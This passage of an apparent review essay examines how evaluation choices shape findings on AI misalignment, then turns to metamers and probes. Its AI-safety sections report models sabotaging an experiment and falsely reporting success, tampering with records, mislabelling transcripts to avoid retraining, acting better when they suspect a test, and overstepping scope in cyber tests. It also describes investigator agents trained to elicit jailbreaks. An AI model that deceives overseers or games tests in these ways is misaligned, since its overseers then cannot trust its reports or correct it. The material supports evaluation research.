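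*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that the experimenters themselves acknowledged, in their supplementary materials, how much the scenario steered the model. The scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result therefore shows that the model could blackmail someone, but not whether it would in a less contrived situation.

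### Anecdotes, controls and leading set-ups

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

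They see the same reliance on anecdote in a widely repeated story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. Nobody has published the full prompts, so readers can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack controls and compare models with perfect behaviour, when even a harmless model makes mistakes. For example, one study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, but a model that was playing badly would make unexpected moves too. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's stronger finding, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

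The cover story can also make a result look more alarming than it is. Nobody would worry if a model wavered between two desserts after researchers told it to recommend one and then said the other was better. Summerfield and colleagues argue that some shutdown experiments have the same structure, because researchers tell the model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. This is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from the result, but a weaker reason to ignore the behaviour, since an agent that wavers over an order to stop can do damage whatever the cause.

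Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that a single example is enough for someone concerned about the worst case. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repeated observation can settle which. They also anticipate the reply that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to scheme. They agree that there is a risk, but consider it a lesser one because people can still tell a compliant model what to do.

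They concede more to the argument that models improve so quickly that a study with every possible control might appear too late to matter. But they reject the argument that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, because overstated findings would damage the whole field's credibility.

Summerfield and colleagues' critique shows that the blackmail rate shouldn't be treated as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a model with access to company email can turn to blackmail under pressure, which they don't deny. Employers can also unintentionally leave an agent with conflicting goals and few good options.

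### New scenarios in 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) were more careful about frequency in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail experiments. They searched for new failures with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, a language model acting as auditor follows a written scenario and plays the people and software that the tested model deals with. The researchers read the transcripts, revised the scenarios and kept the most revealing ones. They then ran each chosen scenario 20 times per model, and another model sorted the outcomes.

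In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. It objected to an experiment that it believed would leave a model unable to withdraw consent to its training. After the project lead overruled it, Gemini secretly replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked specific questions about the data.

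In another scenario, a founder closing a company wanted help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an agent at a fictional version of Anthropic discovered that a published safety result was misleading, and leadership told it to drop the matter. For some of the models, the table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each one misbehaved.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered openly without permission | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
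| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the scenario. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time but never secretly sabotaged the experiment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the worst saboteur but tampered less often than five of the others. The samples are also small, so a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, based on the 95% intervals that Lynch and colleagues report.

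Another reason they give for not ranking the models is that they refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low score for another model may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would have affected it. Revising a scenario could also lower a model's rate of misbehavior. Opus 4.5 leaked information more often in earlier versions of the third scenario, in which a human colleague played a more active part, but it leaked nothing in 20 runs of the final version.

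One of their experiments has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues want. They showed models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, and asked for a label of "compliant" or "non-compliant", so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls when they told it that developers would use non-compliant examples to train the refusals away. The error rate was 28% when they mentioned no consequence, and 17% when they told it that developers would train against the compliant examples instead. Since the transcripts were the same each time, the stated consequence must have caused much of the mislabelling.

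A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 86% to 7%, although the model then usually declined to give a label. An evaluator could have reported a severe or a mild problem from the same model and transcripts, depending on the definition. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models label honestly in general.

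This behaviour can also corrupt the search. Lynch and colleagues asked Petri's auditor to end its report with a label, and told it that developers would retrain non-compliant models to stop refusing. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed the consequence, none of the three models mislabelled an audit. An auditor that shares the tested model's objections might find a fault and fail to report it.

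Evaluators can check an auditing method by testing it on a model with a known fault. Researchers at Anthropic did this in January 2026 with models they had trained to sabotage the company openly, and concluded that their pre-release audits can catch such models. This is a useful positive control, but a model that hides its sabotage would be harder to catch.

### Training an investigator

Petri's auditor starts from a scenario that a person has written. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) trains a model to find its own prompts. This investigator receives a description of a behaviour, or the exact text that the target should produce, and writes a prompt intended to elicit it. Training the investigator takes a lot of compute, but it can then handle new behaviours without a separate search for each.

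The training has three stages:

1. The researchers feed ordinary prompts to the target and record its answers. They then train the investigator to work backwards from each answer to the prompt.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired answer. Further training favours the prompts that make the answer more likely.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage with a penalty for strategies that the investigator has already found.

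Without the penalty, the investigator tended to settle on asking the target to repeat the desired text. The penalty led the investigator to learn other methods, such as writing a heading that the text would naturally follow.

Let *x* be a prompt, *y* the behaviour, *p* the target model's probabilities and *q* the investigator's. The training aims to maximise

E[log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + β₁ × E[−log *q*(*x* | *y*)] + β₂ × E[log *p*(*x*)]

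where E is the average over the prompts that the investigator writes. The first term rewards prompts that produce the behaviour, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards prompts that resemble natural text. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator writes prompts in proportion to *p*(*x* | *y*), which Bayes' rule gives as

*p*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)

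The posterior distribution over prompts describes how likely each prompt is to have come first, given that the target model produced the behaviour. An investigator that follows this distribution favours prompts that are both effective and plausible, whereas one that only maximised success might rely on gibberish.

The same objective yields a propensity bound, which is a minimum for how often the behaviour occurs across natural prompts. With both weights set to 1, the standard inequality behind this kind of approximation gives

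log *p*(*y*) ≥ E[log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*) − log *q*(*x* | *y*)]

Suppose the investigator chooses evenly among 100 prompts, and each produces the behaviour half the time, so the investigator's success rate is 50%. If each prompt makes up only one in a billion natural prompts, the bound is 100 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 20 million. The bound is much lower than the success rate because it accounts for how rare the prompts are.

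The bound can't show that a behaviour is rare, because the investigator may have missed more common ways to trigger it. The bound also depends on what counts as a natural prompt. Li and colleagues use the target model's own probabilities for text, which may differ a great deal from how likely customers are to type it.

The investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, against Llama-3.1 8B, and on 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B. When they tried to elicit false statements, they succeeded 85% of the time. These reported success rates show that the search works very well on the models tested, but they don't measure how often users would encounter the same failures.

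### When a model recognises the test

After many revisions, a scenario can start to look artificial, which may help a model recognise that it is in a test. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Some models mention their suspicion in their answers or reasoning, but others may recognise a test without mentioning it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a harder search can make the model look safer.

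For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't recognise a mild scenario as a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises the test in 20% of runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. A more extreme scenario might make the model misbehave in 30% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test, but if it recognises the test in 90% of runs, the measured rate falls to 3%.

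Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, covers a set of extreme scenarios built from three basic situations. The model often wrote that it was in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency and chose not to report them in full.

Researchers can try to measure the effect by changing the model's internal activations. Without this intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original 2025 scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 7% when Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. The absence of blackmail had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test, although changing its activations may also alter other behaviour.

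A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a coding task designed to tempt models to cheat, and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flaw that nobody had planted. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but it suggests that low cheating rates on obvious traps may overstate the model's honesty.

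Models seem to be recognising tests more often. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that awareness of the test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because a choice shaped by awareness could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

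Anthropic did describe the effect for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Upstox, a brokerage with a news site, reports that the company found a "moderate effect" on alignment-relevant behaviour, and that the model generally became more compliant when it suspected a test. Anthropic didn't think this prevented it from learning about important problems, partly because it also studied the model's internals and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

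Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Those numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely. A model might also misbehave more when it suspects a test because it assumes that nothing in the scenario is real.

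Evaluators are trying to make their scenarios more realistic, and in January 2026 Anthropic released a version of Petri with changes meant to help. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some kinds of misbehaviour that occur only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

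### Failures that nobody designed

Some failures appear while people are using or testing a model for another purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal practical impact.

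In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

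Nobody had kept revising that situation to make the model misbehave, so the objection about leading set-ups is much weaker. The case still doesn't show how often models misbehave this way, because it came to light for being unusual, and a list of incidents leaves out the runs in which a model saw a similar form and left it alone.

A 2026 AISI test of hacking skills can be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because AISI was measuring capability and had not selected the challenge for producing misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. But the model had open internet access and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, so the 21% does not apply to ordinary use.

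Finding such failures afterwards requires searching records, and a weak search can miss them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan of these flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

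Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet. Among the 9.2 million that showed some sign of access, the rate is about one in 2.3 million, and it would be higher for hacking tests alone. These rates are correct only if Claude missed no incidents in its review.

In all four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that behaves differently in tests can therefore cause real harm when it wrongly believes it is in one. These disclosures and the AISI incident came from tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the recent disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason for rating the risk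 of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low".

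## Metamers and the choice of search objective

A model confuses any given image with a vast number of others, so an evaluator searching for these images must specify which ones to prefer. This preference is the search objective. Changing it can reverse a verdict on whether the model is aligned with human perception, even if the model and the target images stay the same.

### From colour vision to neural networks

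Light is a mixture of wavelengths, but human colour vision relies on only three types of sensor. Two physically different lights look identical if they produce the same three responses. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) explains that matches between such lights showed that people don't sense each wavelength separately.

Suppose a scientist records the strength of a light at 31 wavelengths. The eye reduces those 31 numbers to three, which leaves 28 independent ways to alter the light without altering its colour. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, apply the same count to neural networks. If *d* numbers describe an input, and *r* independent directions of small change affect the output, then *d* − *r* directions leave it nearly unchanged. (Formally, *r* is the rank of the Jacobian,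 the matrix of the output's rates of change.)

A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, reduces them to 2,048 just before its final decision, so the image can change slightly in at least 148,480 independent directions while those 2,048 numbers stay nearly the same. Every network of this kind therefore has metamers. It also needs some, because a system that recognises a cup from any angle has to discard information about the angle. A model should be judged on whether it discards the same information as people do, because having metamers is not in itself evidence against it.

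### What people see and hear in a model's metamers

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, introduced a way to test this by turning noise into metamers of natural images and sounds. Feather and colleagues extended it to many more models in 2023. Their search minimised

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

where *A* is the set of activations that the natural image or sound produces at one stage of the model, and *A*′ is the set that the altered noise produces. The search ran for 24,000 steps per metamer. The researchers discarded a metamer unless its activations matched the original's far better than those of randomly paired images or sounds did, and unless the model gave it the same label as the original. An unrecognisable image was therefore unlikely to be the product of a failed search.

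Participants in the metamer experiment saw an image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". They weren't asked whether a metamer looked identical to the original image, because people can notice differences that have nothing to do with recognising an object, and a model could fail that test even if it recognised objects exactly as people do. Guessing would give about 6% correct, and people in an earlier laboratory test had identified about 89% of natural images. With metamers from the last stages of standard models, participants did little better than guessing. The first five models tested included the two that ranked highest at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses to images, so a good score on that benchmark did not rule out the mismatch.

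The hearing test used two-second clips of speech. Participants had to pick the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793, so guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. In the laboratory, they recognized the word in natural speech about 86% of the time. Recognition again fell sharply for metamers from the late stages of both standard models tested, and these metamers sounded like noise.

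Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, made metamers easier to recognise, but training with random alterations of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images in every model. Across 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation between robustness to attack and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A search for small changes that fool a model can therefore rank models differently from a search for large changes that do not affect it.

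Other models also had difficulty recognising the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that much of what a network discards is specific to that network. Passing the test is weaker evidence about a model than failing it. A program that only copied its input couldn't recognise anything, but it would pass because its only metamer of an image is the image itself.

### One loss and three verdicts

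Nanda and colleagues wanted to know why researchers using similar methods had reached opposite conclusions about how human-like networks are. They wrote the search as one loss, a quantity to minimise, with a part that could vary:

loss(*x*) = ‖*g*(*x*ₜ) − *g*(*x*)‖ / ‖*g*(*x*ₜ)‖ + λ × *R*(*x*)

Here *x* is the image the search alters, *x*ₜ is the target image, and *g* gives the network's representation of an image. The first term is small when the network represents the two images similarly. Among images that make this term small, the regulariser *R* favours some over others, and λ sets how strongly.

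A toy model that takes two-pixel images and outputs only the sum of their brightnesses shows how *R* affects which metamer a search finds. If the target is (8, 2), every pair that adds up to 10 is a metamer. With no regulariser, gradient descent changes both pixels by the same amount, so a search that starts from (0, 4) ends at (3, 7), and one that starts from (4, 0) ends at (7, 3). If *R* favours smooth images, the search can end at (5, 5). If *R* rewards difference from the target and brightness runs from 0 to 10, it can end at (0, 10). The model gives the same output for all of these pairs as for the target, but (7, 3) is much more like the target than (0, 10) is.

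Nanda and colleagues compared three choices:

- With no regulariser, *R* is zero and the search only has to match the representation.
- A human-leaning regulariser favours images that are likely to mean something to people. Some versions penalise fine-grained noise. The version behind the main results requires the match to survive small changes of colour, scale and rotation.
- An adversarial regulariser favours images that look as different as possible from the target.

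The researchers scored the results with a forced choice between two options. A judge sees the finished image, the target, and the noise from which the search began, and decides whether the finished image looks closer to the target or to the noise. The alignment score is the share of finished images judged closer to the target. Asking people about every model would have been expensive, so the researchers mostly relied on LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which uses the activations of other neural networks to estimate how different two images look. They averaged four versions of it over 100 images per model.

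The table gives scores for some of the networks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

| Network and training | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, adversarial training | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, standard training | 0% | 21% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 InceptionV3, adversarial training | 23% | 65% | 3% |
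| CIFAR-10 VGG16, adversarial training | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, adversarial training | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, standard training | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ImageNet VGG16, adversarial training | 56% | 56% | 11% |

An evaluator could report that the first network is 79% or 0.3% aligned with human perception, depending only on *R*. In the table, only the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks scored above 3% with the adversarial regulariser. When the search began from much fainter noise, their scores fell from 14% to 3.5% and from 11% to 4.5%.

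With that fainter noise, however, the standard ResNet50 scored 3.5%, the same as the adversarially trained one. Without a regulariser, their scores had differed by 51 points. The adversarial objective was too strong to reveal a difference between the models, as a very large number of jailbreak attempts would be.

The adversarial scores may also be unreliable because the regulariser rewards a large LPIPS distance from the target, and the researchers then used LPIPS to score the result. LPIPS relies on neural networks that make mistakes, and the search may have exploited them, as an adaptive jailbreaker can exploit a faulty judge. People scored only the images made without a regulariser. The adversarial examples that the researchers show look nothing like their targets, so the effect is probably real, but human judges might not have put it at 0.3%.

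### Why earlier studies disagreed

According to Nanda and colleagues, the 2019 metamer study used no regulariser and found that the late layers of standard networks shared nothing with human perception. Other researchers added regularisers that made images smoother or more stable, and got recognisable pictures from the same kinds of layers. If this explanation is right, the regularisers produced some of what looked human in those pictures.

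The evidence only partly supports this. A human-leaning regulariser raised measured alignment from 0% to between 21% and 27% for the standard CIFAR-10 networks, but left it at zero for a standard ImageNet VGG16. This distorts the results, but not enough to make a standard network look well aligned. Several of the more optimistic studies also relied on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures, which probably contributed to their findings.

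In 2023, Feather and colleagues tested a smoothness regulariser with human participants. It made the metamers of AlexNet, a standard network, easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, and it tended to worsen the match with the original activations. With the strongest smoothing at one early stage, only two of 400 images met the researchers' criteria for a metamer. An image that fails those criteria may look natural, but it is weak evidence about what the model ignores.

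Another conflicting finding came from a difference between models. Researchers who studied adversarially trained networks had found human-like late layers even without a regulariser. The first two rows of the table are consistent with this, since the same search gives 63% for the adversarially trained ResNet18 and 0% for the standard one. To resolve the disagreement, a reader therefore has to know both the search method and the networks each team used.

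### Whether to leave out the regulariser

Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to compare models without a regulariser, and their survey of human judges gives good support for this. On the forced choice, the four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks scored 99%, 96%, 82% and 39%, while no standard network scored above 10%. The other objectives hide much of this variation. By the LPIPS measure, ResNet18 leads InceptionV3 by 40 points with no regulariser but by only 14 with the human-leaning regulariser. With the adversarial regulariser, every CIFAR-10 network scores 3% or less.

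But even without a regulariser, a search is more likely to find some images than others. In the two-pixel example, gradient descent changed only the total, because the model responded only to the total, and left the difference between the pixels unchanged. Similarly, a search on a real network tends to leave some of the starting noise in place wherever the network is insensitive to it. The forced choice then tests whether the result looks more like the target or more like that noise. A score of 0% is good evidence that the network tolerates a great deal of noise, but weaker evidence about how it responds to other kinds of image.

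Nanda and colleagues report that the starting point generally made little difference, but their figures for this come from the adversarial search, and both starting points were random noise. Feather and colleagues tried several optimisation methods and found that the method affected how the metamers looked, but people still couldn't recognise them. They acknowledge that the search may not sample a model's metamers evenly. Uneven sampling could exaggerate or hide differences between models, though it can't explain away the unrecognisable images.

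The LPIPS scores were also well below those of the human judges for adversarially trained networks:

| Adversarially trained network, no regulariser | People | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 96% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 InceptionV3 | 82% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG16 | 39% | 4% |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 99.5% | 54% |
| ImageNet VGG16 | 95.5% | 59% |

LPIPS ranked the CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as people did, so it is useful for rough comparisons. It is much less reliable as an absolute measure. The same ResNet18 scored 87% here but 63% in the comparison of regularisers, with a reported spread of plus or minus 26 points on the lower score. Taken alone, the 63% would suggest that people found more than a third of the images closer to noise, but the human judges chose the noise only 4% of the time.

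A different search can shrink the gap between standard and adversarially trained networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) chose a single unit in a network, such as the one that responds to cups, and an image that excites it strongly. They then searched for images that kept the unit's response close to the original while differing as much as possible from that image at an earlier stage, which could be the pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer. Twenty-five people and several other networks then sorted the resulting images into 12 categories.

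When the search maximised the difference in pixels, images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from the standard one. As the search moved to deeper layers, the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the gap narrowed. An evaluator who tested only one depth could misjudge how much adversarial training helps.

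This result doesn't overturn the earlier ones, because the search differed in more than its objective. It preserved one unit's response instead of a whole layer's, and did so only loosely. In a test on the adversarially trained network, the response fell by about a third on average. The search also built its images with a generator trained on natural pictures, which acts as a kind of human-leaning preference even though the loss contains none. The advice to omit the regulariser is sound for comparing networks under one fixed procedure, but the resulting scores depend on that procedure as well as on the networks.

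### Metamers of several networks at once

If unrecognisable metamers come from the quirks of individual networks, a search that has to satisfy several networks should avoid many of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this with a search that switched between three or four networks every ten steps, for 40,000 steps in total. Other networks then classified the resulting metamers. They gave those from late layers the expected label about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's previous experiments.

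Combining networks produced recognisable metamers when the networks were convolutional, building up an image from small neighbouring patches, but not when they were transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to classify, so a metamer can look natural without being recognisable. These results measure recognition by networks rather than by people, although Feather and colleagues had found that the two tend to agree about which metamers are recognisable.

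A metamer that works for a whole group of networks is also an approximate metamer for each member. The same convolutional network can therefore have some late-layer metamers that look like noise and others that look like dogs. Adding networks to the search makes it favor the metamers that look like dogs, without changing any of the networks. A high score for the group is therefore evidence about what its members have in common, but it doesn't rule out a quirk in one member that the others lack.

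Xu and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, such as papers that cite one another. They altered either the items' features or the links until the activations at a chosen layer matched those of the original graph. Several classic designs produced matching activations for very different graphs. Changes to design and training reduced this but did not remove it.

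People can't easily look at a graph with hundreds of features and say whether it resembles another, so the researchers used a mathematical measure, cosine similarity, for features. Their consistency score is

*S* × *M* + (1 − *S*) × (1 − *M*)

where *S* is the similarity between the original and altered features, and *M* is the share of items whose predicted label stays the same. If every label stays the same, *M* is 1 and the score is simply *S*. A network that sorted papers by a few decisive words and ignored the rest would then score badly, even though a librarian might sensibly do the same. The results are good evidence that these networks ignore a great deal. They are weak evidence of a gap between the networks and people, because nobody in the experiment measured what people would ignore.

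### Whether the same search would find fault with people

People have metamers too, as colour vision shows, and recent experiments have found them in more complex images. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, tracked the eyes of 45 participants as they looked at photographs. A computer then generated a new version of each scene from the details that the participant had looked at directly and a blurred copy of the rest. After five seconds of blank screen, the participant saw either the original or a generated scene for a fifth of a second and said whether it was the same as the first. Participants judged many of the generated scenes to be the same as the originals.

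The delay and the brief second view made this task hard, and people could probably tell many of the pairs apart if they saw them side by side. So these metamers reflect what people notice and remember as well as what their eyes can resolve. Still, an evaluator who judged people by a few such pairs could conclude that people invent much of what they see.

People may have strange metamers of their own that nobody can find, a possibility Feather and colleagues raise themselves. Their search needs access to a system's internal responses, and no one has that kind of access to a human brain. They argue that such metamers aren't inevitable, because changes to training and design removed many of them from networks. The argument is reasonable for networks but gives only indirect evidence about people. If one person's metamers would look like noise to another person, the networks' failures in these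 experiments might be normal for any system that recognises things.

Kamao and colleagues searched for human metamers more directly, by using each participant's answers to adjust how much they altered photographs. On each trial, the participant saw the original and the altered image, then one of them again, and had to say which it was. A run of correct answers made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger, so the search converged on the largest change the participant tended to miss.

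Eight people each completed 1,350 trials. They were less sensitive to changes based on an early layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50 than to changes based on later layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less human-like than its later processing. The finding that late-stage metamers are the least recognisable concerns the opposite mismatch. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but a network does not respond to, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that a network responds to but people miss. The two findings are compatible because a network can have the first problem mainly in its late layers and the second mainly in its early ones.

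The search on people was also far weaker than the search on networks. It covered 18 directions of change that the researchers chose in advance, with 25 trials per direction at each of three distances from the centre of the participant's gaze. The search on a network took 24,000 steps for each image and could calculate at every step how to adjust every pixel. Part of the apparent gap between people and networks may therefore arise because researchers can search a network much more thoroughly than a person.

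Researchers can get around this limit to some extent by searching a network and showing the results to people. Tausani and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in which adversarially trained networks helped to create subtle image changes that made people worse at recognising objects. Talbot and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to make people better at it. Subtle image changes can therefore alter human perception as well as a machine's, so human perception is not a fixed standard. But the networks used to create these changes already resemble people in some ways, so this approach would miss any weakness that people don't share with such networks.

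A standard network whose metamers look like noise still fails a test of whether it treats images as its users do, whatever weaknesses the users have. The human evidence matters more when someone claims that people are free of such faults, or that a good enough network would have none.

Studies of primates come closer to an equal test. Tausani and colleagues describe research that used network models of the primate visual system to design images that change the activity of real neurons, and to study how well visual neurons withstand adversarial changes. Such methods depend on how accurately the network models the brain. Tausani and colleagues' own search needs no model of the brain because it uses only recorded responses, and in simulations it still worked when they recorded only a small fraction of the units in a layer. In principle, an experimenter could use it to run the same search on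 a monkey's visual neurons and an artificial network, with the same objective and number of images.

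## Probes and maps of a model's internals

Metamers show which differences between inputs a model ignores. Evaluators usually use a probe to look for information in a model's activations, such as dangerous knowledge or a sign that the model's answer conflicts with what it represents internally as true. The probe's power can change the verdict as much as a regulariser changes a metamer.

### How a probe reads activations

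To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on labeled inputs, such as statements marked true or false, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits the probe to predict the labels from these activations, without changing the model, and tests it on new inputs.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

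score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

It answers "true" if the score is above zero. This amounts to dividing the space of possible activations with a flat boundary.

A linear probe can miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated way. Suppose a model represents risk with two activations, so that harmless requests cluster around zero and dangerous ones form a ring around them. No straight line separates the ring from its centre, so a linear probe would classify at most about three-quarters of a balanced set correctly. A probe that added the squares of the two activations would classify every request correctly. An evaluator with only the linear probe might conclude that the model encoded little information about which requests were dangerous.

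*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) reviews the arguments for linear and non-linear probes. A network that sorts inputs into categories has to make them linearly separable just before its final decision, which favours linear probes at the last layer. Earlier layers don't have this constraint, and since networks are highly non-linear, some researchers think a probe should be as flexible as the model.

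A flexible probe's results are hard to interpret because the probe can learn the task itself. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of a language model attached to a frozen image encoder and trained to write captions. The language model is in principle a very large probe of the encoder, but good captions would not prove that the encoder knows how to write English.

### Control tasks and description length

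Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has memorised its labels. In a control task, the researcher keeps the activations but replaces the real labels with random ones. If the real task is to predict parts of speech, the control might assign each word an arbitrary category, so that "cat" is always in category 7 and "dinner" always in category 3. The model can't have learned these categories, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

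Suppose two probes get these results:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 88% | 60% | 28 points |
| Large non-linear | 94% | 92% | 2 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 94% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. This low selectivity makes the probe a poor test of whether the property is present, but doesn't show that it is absent.

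Linear probes can memorise too. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 training examples. Evaluators who use only linear probes therefore still need a control.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected to preferring weaker probes. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label:

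information = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty that remains given the activations

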